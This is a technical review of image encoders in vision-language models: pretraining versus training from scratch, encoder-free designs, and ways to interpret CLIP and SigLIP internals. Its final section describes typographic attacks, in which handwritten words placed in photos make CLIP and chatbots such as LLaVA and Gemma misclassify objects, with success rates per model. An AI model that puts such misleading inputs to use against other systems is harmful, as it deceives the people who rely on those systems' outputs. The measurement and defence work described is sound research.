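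A developer who downloads an encoder doesn't have to pretrain it, so Brown and colleagues also tested the case where pretraining doesn't count toward the compute budget. They fixed the joint training at 2.7 × 10²¹ operations and gave the MetaCLIP encoder an additional 1.4 × 10²¹ to 9.0 × 10²¹ operations of pretraining. More pretraining raised the encoder's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.4% to 84.4%. But question answering was best after the shortest pretraining, and an encoder trained from scratch did equally well. This fits the finding that linear classifiers are a mediocre guide to how useful an encoder is to a language model.

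A pretrained encoder also didn't help a language model that had already learned from text, even when the encoder's pretraining compute wasn't counted. Brown and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a trillion text tokens, then on another third of a trillion tokens that included images. The model did worse with the pretrained MetaCLIP encoder than with one trained from scratch, mostly on text, charts and visual detail. They suggest that a new encoder adapts to the language model from its first update, whereas MetaCLIP's features lack fine detail and have to be reshaped by a language model that already relies on text. They did not test this explanation directly.

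The image-only encoder performed about as well as the others when training continued on enough captioned images, even though image-only encoders do very poorly at recognizing text in images when they stay frozen in LLaVA's recipe. DINOv2's poor scores therefore show what a frozen encoder lacks, and further training can apparently supply much of it.

The results also make captioning look better than it did in OpenAI's early tests of zero-shot classification. For question answering, the captioning encoders were as good as the one trained by matching images with texts. An encoder trained from scratch is also a captioning encoder, since it has no loss of its own and learns only from the language model's mistakes in predicting captions. The experiments cast doubt on the need for a separate pretraining stage and for matching images with texts, but not on the value of captions.

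The term "from scratch" also needs qualifying, because even the models trained this way benefited indirectly from a separately pretrained encoder. For joint training, the team replaced the web captions with ones generated by Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a vision-language model whose own encoder began with CLIP-style training. Every design used the same captions, so the comparison is fair, but the lifetime budget excludes the computation used to generate the captions.

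The study is also a limited guide for anyone deciding whether to download SigLIP 2. Its encoders were pretrained on the same images used in the later joint training, so pretraining could not add new ones. A released encoder has often been trained on billions of images that the developer doesn't have. Even the longest pretraining in the study took well under half the computation used to train SigLIP 2's image encoder.

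### Parameters reserved for images

Leaving out the encoder altogether worsened results for the 1.7-billion-parameter language model at a budget of 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. Every design except the plain encoder-free model adds 400 million parameters.

| Design | Visual questions | Of these, text and charts | Language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch encoder | 44.4 | 38.2 | 49.7 |
| Encoder-free | 39.0 | 25.2 | 50.7 |
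| Encoder-free, with a wider language model | 38.6 | 29.3 | 51.3 |
| Vision-only modules in layers 1–8 | 45.0 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| Vision-only modules in layers 21–28 | 35.1 | 23.3 | 49.8 |
| Similar modules in layers 1–8, open to text as well | 42.3 | 30.8 | 51.2 |

The encoder-free model trails the model with an encoder by 5.4 points, and by 13 on text and charts. Enlarging its language model slightly improves language scores but doesn't help with images. To improve image performance, the added parameters have to be used only for images.

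The score of 44.4 may slightly overstate the encoder's benefit, because Brown and colleagues chose its size and shape after trying several in this same setting. But the alternatives scored between 41.1 and 44.0, and all of them beat the encoder-free model, even the smallest, which had 50 million parameters and scored two points higher.

The vision-only modules show that these parameters don't have to form a separate network. In an ordinary transformer layer, a feed-forward network F updates each token's vector h. The modified layer adds a second network, ΔF, for image tokens. Apart from a normalisation step, the update is

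h′ = h + F(h) + m ΔF(h)

where m is 1 for an image token and 0 for a text token. The default version adds vision-only weights to the attention step in the same way. The additions start with no effect, so the model begins training as an ordinary language model, and text passes through it exactly as before.

The extra parameters are as useful as an encoder when they are in the first eight of 28 layers, but in the last eight they make the model worse than it would be without them. Brown and colleagues think that image tokens benefit most from separate processing while they still resemble raw patches. When the team added images to the pretrained language model, a design with separate image weights in every layer did worse than one with them only in the first eight, even though it had 3.5 times as many of these weights.

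An encoder-free model seems to develop something like an encoder in its shared layers. In a layer-by-layer comparison, its image tokens' vectors keep changing substantially through layers 4 to 13. With vision-only modules, most of the change is over by layer 8. The comparison shows where visual processing happens but not what those layers compute. The layers that interpret the encoder-free model's images must also process text, which may explain why it is weaker.

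The disadvantage didn't shrink with model size in these experiments. With a language model of 6.4 billion parameters, the encoder-free version trailed by 5.4 to 5.6 points at each of three budgets. Across all sizes, it needed about three times as much computation to match a model with an encoder. The vision-only modules performed about as well as the encoder throughout. They also let the model start its answer sooner, because no separate network has to process the image first.

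### Conflicting scaling laws

Earlier work had reached a different conclusion. In 2025, Shukor and colleagues trained models from scratch, with and without an encoder, and fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. The encoder-free models matched or slightly beat the others, mainly at smaller sizes.

Brown and colleagues trace the disagreement to two decisions in that study. The learning rate may have been too low for the encoder, which would have held back only the models that had one. The laws also predict an average of the losses on plain text, captions, and documents that mix text with images. Most of this average has little to do with vision, so it can hide a visual weakness. When Brown and colleagues measured the loss on captions of unseen images alone, the encoder-free models were clearly worse, and this loss tracked their question-answering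 scores.

The second explanation is convincing because their own data show the same split. The encoder-free model lost 5.4 points on visual questions and none on language. This result shows that an average can conceal a gap, but not how large the gap was in Shukor's models.

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, published by Chen and colleagues in September 2026, presents another set of scaling laws for encoder-free models. Brown and colleagues list it among studies that typically compare encoder-free models with models that use a pretrained encoder. Such a comparison changes the pretraining, the reserved parameters and their position at once, so it can't show which of them causes a difference.

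### Kimi's move away from SigLIP

The Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI show the same change in practice. Kimi-VL, from April 2025, has a 400-million-parameter image encoder called MoonViT. According to the *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot initialized MoonViT with SigLIP's So400m weights and trained it further. Moonshot also interpolated SigLIP's position embeddings to fit other image sizes and packed the patches of several images into one long sequence, so the encoder can process images at their original resolution without wasting computation.

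*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model whose joint training includes images from the start. For a fixed total of text and image tokens, Moonshot got better results from a small, constant share of images than from adding many late. Brown and colleagues similarly found that their models answered visual questions worse if the first 25% to 75% of training contained only text, even though the total number of images was the same.

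Moonshot stopped using SigLIP weights with Kimi K3, released in July 2026. It started the new encoder, MoonViT-V2, from random weights and trained it jointly with the language model to predict the next token. The stated reason was stability. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of notes by Diogenes / Oratis on Moonshot's technical report, a version that started from SigLIP had persistently larger gradients in its image encoder, with frequent spikes. A gradient determines how far each training step moves the weights, so a spike can damage what a model has already learned. The encoder trained from scratch avoided this problem and matched the SigLIP version on vision tests.

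This doesn't prove that SigLIP's weights caused the spikes. The baseline was Moonshot's earlier encoder, MoonViT-3D, according to another summary of the report, arxiviq's *Kimi K3*. AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2*, a repackaged copy of the new encoder, lists two architectural features under training stability: a simpler form of normalisation and layers without bias terms. SigLIP has neither, so some of the improvement may come from the architecture rather than the random start.

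Moonshot also had little to gain from a free pretrained encoder, which could save only a tiny part of the training cost. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 401 million parameters for the encoder and 2.8 trillion for the whole model, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Instability in a training run of that size, however, could be very expensive. Diogenes and Oratis caution that the result may not apply to small-scale fine-tuning.

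### Gemma 4 12B and Inkling

Models without a separate image encoder date back at least to Fuyu-8B, which Adept released in 2023. Google took the same approach with one of the five models in its Gemma 4 family. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the 12B model replaces a 550-million-parameter image encoder with a 35-million-parameter projection. The model cuts the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, each with 6,912 colour values, and maps each patch to one token with a single matrix multiplication. It then adds position embeddings for the patch's row and column, normalises the result, and leaves the rest of the image processing to the language model. It treats sound in a similar way. Google gives simpler memory use as one reason for the design.

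The other four models keep a frozen image encoder, which allows a rough comparison:

| Gemma 4 model | Image encoder | Text only (MMLU Pro) | Images, college-level (MMMU Pro) | Infographics (InfographicVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4B | 150 million parameters | 69.4 | 52.6 | 70.0 |
| 12B | None | 77.2 | 69.1 | 88.4 |
| 26B-A4B | 550 million parameters | 82.6 | 73.8 | 89.3 |
| 31B | 550 million parameters | 85.2 | 76.9 | 92.0 |

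The 12B model shows no sign of a serious loss from lacking an encoder. Such a loss should make it weaker on images than on text. On the text test, its score is about 60% of the way from E4B's to 26B-A4B's, while on the two image tests it is 78% and 95% of the way. There is no sign of a serious loss even on infographics, which contain the kind of text and charts that Brown's encoder-free models handled worst. However, E4B has a smaller encoder than the larger models. The table also has no 12B model with an encoder, so we can't tell from it how much better such a model would have been or how much less training it would have needed.

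Gemma 4 12B's scores are compatible with the experiments at Meta, because a design that needs three times the computation to reach a given score can still reach it with enough training. Image resolution may also have affected the results, since Brown's encoder-free models were trained on 224-pixel images, whereas Google reports Gemma's scores for images of up to 1,120 tokens.

Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, replaces the encoder with a small four-layer network that merges neighbouring patches step by step. Brown and colleagues tried a similar network with only about 40 million parameters. With 224-pixel images, it scored 35.9, lower than a simple linear layer. When it compressed 640-pixel images into the same 256 tokens, it matched the encoder. This is an important exception to their general result, and it suggests that resolution could matter.

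Thinking Machines Lab nevertheless went back to an encoder, with 292 million parameters, in Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small. The two designs are also less distinct than the name "encoder-free" suggests, since Inkling's four layers are a small network used only for images.

### When a finished encoder is worth having

Studies that favour reusing a pretrained encoder do far less training after the encoder is connected to the language model than studies that question reuse. All 210 models in the October comparison follow LLaVA-1.5's recipe, which uses about 1.2 million training examples. When Brown and colleagues added images to their pretrained language model, they trained the new encoder on roughly 300 million captioned images, judging by the share of image tokens in the mixture, which is close to the size of CLIP's own dataset. An encoder with random weights can learn useful visual features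 from 300 million images but is very unlikely to do so from one million.

The difference in computation is similar. Training LLaVA-1.5 took 210 GPU-hours, or at most 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, and training SigLIP 2's image encoder took about 100 times as many. No result from Meta or Moonshot suggests that a group with LLaVA's budget should train without a pretrained encoder.

The benefit may disappear for a company that trains on hundreds of millions of images anyway. Qwen3-VL's developers, for example, trained their SigLIP 2 encoder so much further that the starting weights may not have mattered much. Neither study tested between one million and a few hundred million images, so it is unclear where the benefit ends.

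Even a developer with a large budget may choose a separately pretrained encoder. Google trained Gemma 4 31B on 10,240 chips and used a frozen encoder, as it had with Gemma 3. Freezing the encoder limits the visual features a model can learn, which is why the choice of encoder matters much more in the October comparison than in Meta's.

This debate concerns only models that answer in text. An image encoder trained inside a language model has no matching text encoder to turn captions into comparable embeddings, so it can't replace CLIP or SigLIP in search, zero-shot classification or data filtering.

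## What can be read from an encoder's internals

Researchers can use the text encoder in CLIP or SigLIP to label parts of the image encoder. The text encoder maps any phrase to a direction in the shared space, which researchers can then compare with each part. The resulting labels are guesses, so researchers test them by changing a labelled part and checking whether the model's output changes as expected from the label.

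### Neurons that respond to an idea

A neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes, and its value for a given image is its activation. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the 2,560 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized ResNet version of CLIP. For each neuron, they looked at the images that activate it most, a synthetic image that a program adjusts until the activation is high, and the English words that activate it most when they appear in a picture.

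One CLIP neuron responds to photos of Spider-Man in costume, comic drawings of him, spiders, and a picture of the word "spider". Other CLIP neurons respond just as flexibly to a region, an emotion, a season or an art style. Goh and colleagues call these multimodal neurons and compare them to neurons in the human brain that respond to photos, drawings and the written name of the same person. By contrast, a person detector in an older vision network responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawings or written text.

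They judged 76% of 50 sampled neurons to be interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and the other 6% made no sense to them. Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

These judgements rest mainly on the strongest activations, which can be misleading. To check a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, the team labelled about 650 images by hand across the full range of activations. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, so the label fits there. Another neuron responds most strongly to flags and country names from East Africa, but at medium activations, which are much more common, it seems to respond mostly to people's ethnicity.

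Single neurons also give an incomplete picture. A classifier that used an average of three neurons per ImageNet class had the right class among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, compared with 95% for the best CLIP model without any labelled examples. According to OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* announcement, CLIP can often recognise that a photo was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no neuron specific to San Francisco.

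### Splitting the embedding into heads and patches

Each layer of a vision transformer adds its results to the vectors that pass through it, so the final class token is a sum whose terms researchers can examine separately. A layer makes its additions in two steps. The first is self-attention, which has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. The second is an MLP, a small network that processes each vector on its own.

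Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write CLIP's image embedding as

x = P z⁰ + Σₗ P aˡ + Σₗ P mˡ

where z⁰ is the initial class token, aˡ and mˡ are what the attention step and the MLP of layer l add to it, and P is the final linear map into the shared space. The attention terms split further into one vector for each patch i and head h:

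c(i, l, h) = P α(i, l, h) W(l, h) zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the patch's vector as it enters the layer, α is the attention weight that the class token gives it, and W is the matrix that determines which information the head copies. Summing c over all patches gives a head's contribution, and summing it over all layers and heads gives a patch's contribution. The formulas leave out a normalisation step, which the full method accounts for. The dot product of a caption's vector with a sum is the sum of the individual dot products, so one can calculate how much each head or patch adds to the caption's score.

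To find out which terms matter, the researchers used mean-ablation. They replaced a term with its average over many images, which removed its information about the particular image. They tested models that other developers had trained on LAION data. Replacing all the MLP terms of a ViT-L/14 lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing the attention terms of all but the last four layers also made little difference. This test measures only direct contributions to the embedding. An early layer that adds almost nothing directly can still be essential because later heads use its output.

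### Labelling the heads

The last four layers of the ViT-L/14 have 64 heads. Gandelsman and colleagues label them with an algorithm called TEXTSPAN:

1. Compute the head's contribution for each image in a large set.
2. From a pool of 3,498 descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT, pick the one whose direction accounts for most of the variation in these contributions.
3. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the other descriptions, then pick again.

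Many of the resulting lists have an obvious theme. Layers and heads are numbered from zero.

| Layer and head | Theme | Two of the top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 21, 11 | Places in the world | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| 22, 11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| 22, 1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
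| 22, 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
| 23, 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3" |

Other heads have no clear theme. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TEXTSPAN to six models and found that larger ones are generally easier to interpret. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that later work also found heads in the last layers that respond to letters. Suppressing such heads is a possible defence against misleading text in images.

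Gandelsman and colleagues tested the descriptions by keeping only the part of each head's contribution that its 60 descriptions can express and replacing the rest with averages. Accuracy was still 72.8%. This is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems, because almost any 60 descriptions would cover most of the directions in which a head's output can vary. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the rank of each head's matrix W as 64, so there are at most 64 such directions. Better evidence is that the ChatGPT descriptions gave higher accuracy than common words or random directions at every list length tested, starting from 10.

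Gentile and colleagues label individual directions within a head from the weights alone, so no choice of images can bias the labels. They apply singular value decomposition to W, which splits it into pairs of directions, one that the head reads from and one that it writes to, each pair with a strength. They then describe the direction the head writes to in words. The labels for the strongest one in head 8 of layer 23 include "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". The method shows only what a head can write, because how much it writes in each direction depends on the image and the attention weights.

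### Removing heads tied to a misleading cue

Waterbirds is a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Classifiers often rely on the background and misclassify water birds on land. Gandelsman and colleagues hand-picked the heads whose TEXTSPAN descriptions referred to locations, then mean-ablated them. The table gives each model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

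| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five attempts | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The labels account for about 15 of the 25 points gained by ViT-L/14, because removing random heads and keeping the best attempt also gains 10 points. In the other two models, the labels account for 5 or 6 points. An improvement after removing heads is weak evidence without a control like this. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed the heads of a Base-size CLIP one at a time and found that removing a single harmful head, whatever its label, could raise retrieval recall by up to 1.2%.

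The researchers also tested the split into patches by scoring each patch's contribution against the name of the pictured object and comparing the resulting map with hand-drawn outlines. The overlap was 54.5%, up from 47.5% for the best earlier method of explaining a transformer's output. *TraceCLIP* (2026) uses the same kind of patch contributions as local features that can be compared directly with text.

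*SAP-ViT* (2026) warns that a patch vector these maps mark as influential may contain information from elsewhere in the picture, because self-attention has mixed information between patches many times by the last layers.

### Does SigLIP allow the same split?

Only in part. SigLIP has no class token. Its attention-pooling layer combines the final patch vectors hᵢ and then applies an MLP:

u = Σₕ Σᵢ α(i, h) W(h) hᵢ

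x = u + MLP(LN(u))

LN is a normalisation step. The formula follows the description of SigLIP 2 in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), and *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) describes the first SigLIP's pooling in the same way.

The vector u splits exactly by head and patch, as in CLIP. The MLP's output does not, because the MLP is nonlinear and its output for a sum is not the sum of its outputs for the parts. How much this matters depends on how much of the embedding's information comes from the MLP, which one could measure by replacing the MLP's output with its average and checking how much accuracy falls. The loss might be small, since CLIP's MLPs add little directly, but CLIP's result may not hold for a different layer in a different model.

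*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* avoids the problem by passing each patch alone through the pooling layer, including the MLP, as if that patch received all the attention, and comparing the result with the caption. The patches' scores form a map, but they no longer add up to the real score. The CLIP version of the technique gave uninterpretable maps for a MetaCLIP 2 encoder with 32 layers, perhaps because so many layers had mixed the patches' information too thoroughly.

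In CLIP's ResNets, a nonlinear step follows every addition, so the layers' contributions to the embedding can't be separated. But the attention pooling has no MLP, so its output can be split exactly. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) uses this to divide the embedding into contributions from every pair of a final-layer neuron and a pooling head.

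### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons and heads are the units that a network happens to have. A sparse autoencoder learns new ones. It is a small separate network that researchers train on an encoder's internal vectors. From a vector v it computes

f = σ(W₁(v − b))

v̂ = W₂ f + b

where σ sets weak or negative values to zero. The list f contains the activations of the autoencoder's features, and each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction v̂. In the simplest version, training minimises

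L = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σₖ |fₖ|

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. Other versions drop the second term and keep only the K largest activations.

Sparse autoencoders require only vectors as input, so they work with SigLIP despite its pooling. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies them to SigLIP and to CLIP's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5. A person names a feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

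The researchers also measure how specific each feature is. Let aₙ be its activation for image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let sₙₘ be the cosine similarity of images n and m according to DINOv2, the encoder trained without captions. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity, weighted by the activations, over all pairs of different images:

MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

(The paper's equation divides by the number of pairs instead. A feature active for only a few images would then score close to zero, which does not fit the reported scores of up to 1.00.) A feature that responds only to close-ups of koalas scores 0.9. In 1,000 comparisons, people saw the top 16 images for each of two neurons and chose the more focused set. They chose the neuron with the higher score 79% of the time, ranging from 56% when the two scores were nearly equal to 94% when they were far apart.

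No original CLIP neuron scored above 0.01 in any layer tested. In autoencoders with no more features than the layer has neurons, the best features scored between 0.57 and 0.86. Part of this difference comes from how the score is calculated. An ordinary neuron is rarely at its minimum value, so after rescaling, almost every image counts towards its average. A sparse feature is zero for most images, so those images don't count.

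The score also depends on which images DINOv2 represents as similar. A Spider-Man feature that responds to photos, drawings and the character's written name would probably score low, even though it stands for one idea. The features are also incomplete, since a reconstruction with 20 active features per image captures only 66.8% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. Using 50 raises this to 74.9% but makes the features less specific.

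### Turning features up and down

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers inserted an autoencoder between CLIP and LLaVA's projector and fixed one feature at a chosen value in every patch. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised a feature for pencils, the poem took on attributes of pencils and was eventually only about pencils. They also lowered a feature for knives while LLaVA described a photo of a cutting board. LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still mentioned the strawberries.

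In a larger test, they asked LLaVA to describe the white image in one word while they raised each of 1,000 features in turn. The average similarity between the answer and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Correct class names for ImageNet pictures average 0.283, so the intervention closed about two thirds of the gap. However, CLIP computed these similarities, so the test partly relies on the model it evaluates.

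The knife example used negative feature values, which subtract the feature's direction from every patch, whereas a value of zero would only remove the feature's contribution. The example shows that the direction represents "knife" for the language model, but the model might still detect the knives through other features if this one were only set to zero.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes a test that trains a linear classifier on the autoencoder's features, removes those with the largest weights for a class, and measures how far accuracy on that class falls. The test then compares this fall with the features' specificity scores, since a very specific feature may still be unimportant. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) adds a property it calls information scope, which is how much a feature depends on the rest of the image. Two CLIP features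 can have the same meaning but differ in scope.

### Embeddings as short lists of words

Sparse autoencoders learn their directions from data, and a person has to name them afterwards. Another approach starts with named directions. Bhalla and colleagues (2024) write a CLIP embedding as a weighted sum of a few word embeddings. Gentile and colleagues use the same idea to label directions inside heads. If the rows of Γ are the embeddings of the words in a large vocabulary, the task is to find weights c with

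as few non-zero entries as possible, subject to ‖v − Γᵀc‖² ≤ ε and c ≥ 0

Checking every combination of words would take too long, so the usual algorithm is greedy. It picks the word most similar to v, subtracts that word's contribution, picks the word most similar to the remainder, recalculates all the weights, and repeats until the list reaches a set length.

A list can express combinations that the vocabulary lacks. If "red apple" is not an entry, the nearest single word is either "red" or "apple", while a list can contain both. But choosing words only for accuracy can produce an incoherent list, so Gentile and colleagues add a bonus for words similar to those already chosen. This makes the list easier to read, but when a direction mixes several things, it favours a coherent list over an accurate one.

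Requiring positive weights matters too. Bu and Gandelsman allow negative weights, and they describe one neuron-head pair as "routers" (+2.10), "tutorials" (−0.99) and "spur" (−0.94). Subtracting "tutorials" from "routers" is hard to interpret. With positive and negative weights, a large enough vocabulary can also reproduce any vector, even a random one, so an accurate reconstruction is informative only if the list of words is short.

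Even a perfect list of the concepts in an embedding would leave out how they relate. The list "red, blue, cube, sphere" does not record which object is red, even if the embedding contains that information.

### The modality gap

The modality gap, the separation of image and text embeddings into two narrow cones, complicates all labelling with text. In CLIP, a photo and its own caption typically have a cosine of 0.3, which puts the two vectors about 73 degrees apart. Mantini and Shah report the gap in SigLIP as well as CLIP.

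Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues, who first described it in 2022, argue that it exists from the start of training because a network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. The image and text encoders start with different cones, and in their account training preserves the separation. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including the contrastive loss, mismatched pairs, the temperature, too little training, and captions that contain less information than their images.

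*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews experiments on these explanations. In one, moving the two groups of embeddings towards each other increased the loss, which suggests that training settles into a local minimum when the temperature scale is high. In another, neither the starting weights nor the difference between image and text data accounted for the gap. The review concludes that the mechanism is still not understood.

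Some simple algebra at least shows why training has little reason to close a gap. Suppose every image embedding has a component g along some direction, every text embedding has −g along the same direction, and the rest of each vector is perpendicular to it. If x′ and y′ are the remaining parts scaled to length one, then

x · y = −g² + (1 − g²) x′ · y′

The term −g² is the same for every pair, so it cancels in the softmax loss, and the bias can offset it in the sigmoid loss. A higher temperature scale offsets the factor 1 − g². Unless the scale reaches a cap, both losses can therefore be as low with this kind of gap as without it, which explains how a gap can persist, whatever creates it.

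The gap is a problem for word lists because positive combinations of word embeddings stay in the text cone and can't reach the image cone. Subtracting the average image embedding from the images and the average text embedding from the words removes a constant offset like the one above. Such an offset doesn't affect TEXTSPAN, which uses only the variation in a head's output around its average.

The modality gap may be more than a constant offset between image and text embeddings. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* cites cases in which trying to narrow the gap after training, by shifting one group of embeddings or deleting a few dimensions, made performance worse. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap has no single consequence or remedy across all tasks.

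Mantini and Shah treat the gap between image and text embeddings as a misalignment that one matrix, learned from a few labelled images, can correct. On photos of textures, the matrix reduced the overlap between the angles of matching and non-matching pairs, which was 0.539 without it. This shows that the matrix improves classification, but the overlap may not come from the gap, since a constant offset changes all the cosines in the same way.

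### Concepts spread over many units

CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each person. A neuron with a clear label can have several functions. When Bu and Gandelsman approximated each neuron's contribution to the embedding by a single direction, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. Using four directions per neuron raised it only to 70.0%.

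Dividing the neurons into smaller units helps. When Bu and Gandelsman gave each neuron-head pair one direction instead, accuracy stayed at 70.7%. Replacing the least important 80% of pairs with their averages lowered accuracy by only about five points. A pair can also be more specific than its neuron. One neuron responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through head 21 is strongest for butterflies on clothing. This is good evidence that pairs are better units than whole neurons. However, some pairs still respond to unrelated things, and the model has about 147,000 pairs, so labeling just the most important fifth would take about 29,000 labels.

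Sparse autoencoders are the more common solution to this problem, but their features are less stable than the feature names suggest. Gentile and colleagues cite findings that autoencoders trained on similar data can learn entirely different features, and that a general feature sometimes fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. Goh and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in CLIP's own neurons. The United States neuron often stays inactive on images that activate the West Coast neuron, so a search using only the United States neuron would miss many of them.

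### Labels that fit the examples

A label can overstate what a head does. The "counting" head's descriptions include groups of people and written numbers, so it evidently responds to something related to number, but this does not establish that it counts, and CLIP is poor at counting objects. Social associations also need careful interpretation. OpenAI found a neuron that responds to the Middle East and is associated with terrorism, but finding such a neuron does not show how much it affects any particular classification. Outsiders also can't trace the association to its source, because CLIP's training data are private.

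A label is more credible if it correctly predicts something that wasn't used to choose it. CLIP has a neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". OpenAI predicted that adding dollar signs to a photo of a dog would make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, and it did. The location heads passed a similar test, since their labels came from general images and removing them improved results on Waterbirds more than removing random heads did. Few of the labels in these studies have passed such a test, and most are based on a person's impression of the top images.

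### Pooled embeddings and patch features

TEXTSPAN and most of the related methods explain the embedding, but a vision-language model uses the patch features. A head's label describes what it adds to the class token, and the same head may add something else to the patches. LLaVA also takes CLIP's features from before the last layer, so the heads in that layer do not affect LLaVA. Those heads make up a quarter of the 64 that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled in a model of the same design.

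The patch features are also hard to interpret inside the language model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3, activations on text tokens can be interpreted directly, while those on image tokens "remain opaque". The paper therefore maps which parts of the picture the SigLIP encoder attends to, which shows where information comes from but not what that information is.

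The best reply is to work on the patch features directly, as the LLaVA experiments with pencils and knives do. *Head Pursuit* (2025) goes further and examines attention heads inside LLaVA's language model. It selects the 16 or 32 heads whose output on image patches is best explained by concepts relevant to a dataset. Intervening on these heads disrupted classification significantly, and the researchers used random heads from the same layers as a control.

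Some of what a vision-language model does with an image may have no counterpart in the encoder. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found neurons that respond to image content outside the encoder, in transformers pretrained only on text, and changing them could remove a concept from a caption.

### Encoders changed by later training

The encoders in PaliGemma, OpenVLA and Qwen3-VL were all trained further after their release, so labels made for the released weights may no longer apply. Labels for the later layers are the most useful and also the most likely to stop applying. Fine-tuning changed CLIP's later layers most in the TRACER experiments, and the heads that contribute most to the embedding are in the last four layers.

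The most encouraging evidence comes from Gentile and colleagues, who compared CLIP's heads before and after fine-tuning. Training mainly changed the strength of existing directions and turned them slightly towards the new task, adding few entirely new ones. If this holds generally, labels assigned before fine-tuning remain a reasonable starting point, and checking them takes little work because the method needs no images.

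This method needs a text encoder that still shares an embedding space with the image encoder. Qwen3-VL trained its SigLIP 2 image encoder with a language model's loss, which does nothing to keep it aligned with SigLIP 2's text encoder. A sparse autoencoder would still work on Qwen3-VL's encoder, but researchers would have to train a new one and name its features again.

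## Misleading images and poisoned training data

A system built on CLIP or SigLIP can also inherit the encoder's faults. How much a fault affects the system depends on which encoder output it uses and how much further training its developers did. A defence that protects the encoder's similarity score may therefore do little for a chatbot that uses the patch features.

### Words that override the picture

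In 2021, OpenAI's researchers stuck a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* also describes a dog that CLIP classified as a pizza because the word "pizza" was in the picture. OpenAI named these inputs typographic attacks. They exploit CLIP's ability to read, which lowers its training loss because captions on the web often repeat words that are visible in the image, such as a brand name.

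*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photos of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The models chose between the name of the object and the word on the note, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, the researchers painted over the word in a second copy of each photo.

| Model | Word painted over | Word visible |
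|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| CLIP-type ViT-B/16 trained on LAION data | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's encoder followed the note about two times out of three. Both LLaVA models use this encoder but name the object more often than it does, so the patch features evidently contain information about the object that the cosine score doesn't use. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model makes a system less vulnerable, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 12B does worse than the 4B version (52% against 58%) with the same encoder.

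Filtering training data by CLIP score seems to make the problem worse. Among ViT-B/16 models trained on selections from DataComp's pool, one trained on unfiltered pairs named the object 88.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% for one trained on pairs with high CLIP scores. A likely reason is that CLIP gives a high score to an image that contains the words of its caption, so the filter keeps many such images and a model trained on them learns to read text better. The filtered data may also produce a more capable model overall, which would read text better even without more of these images.

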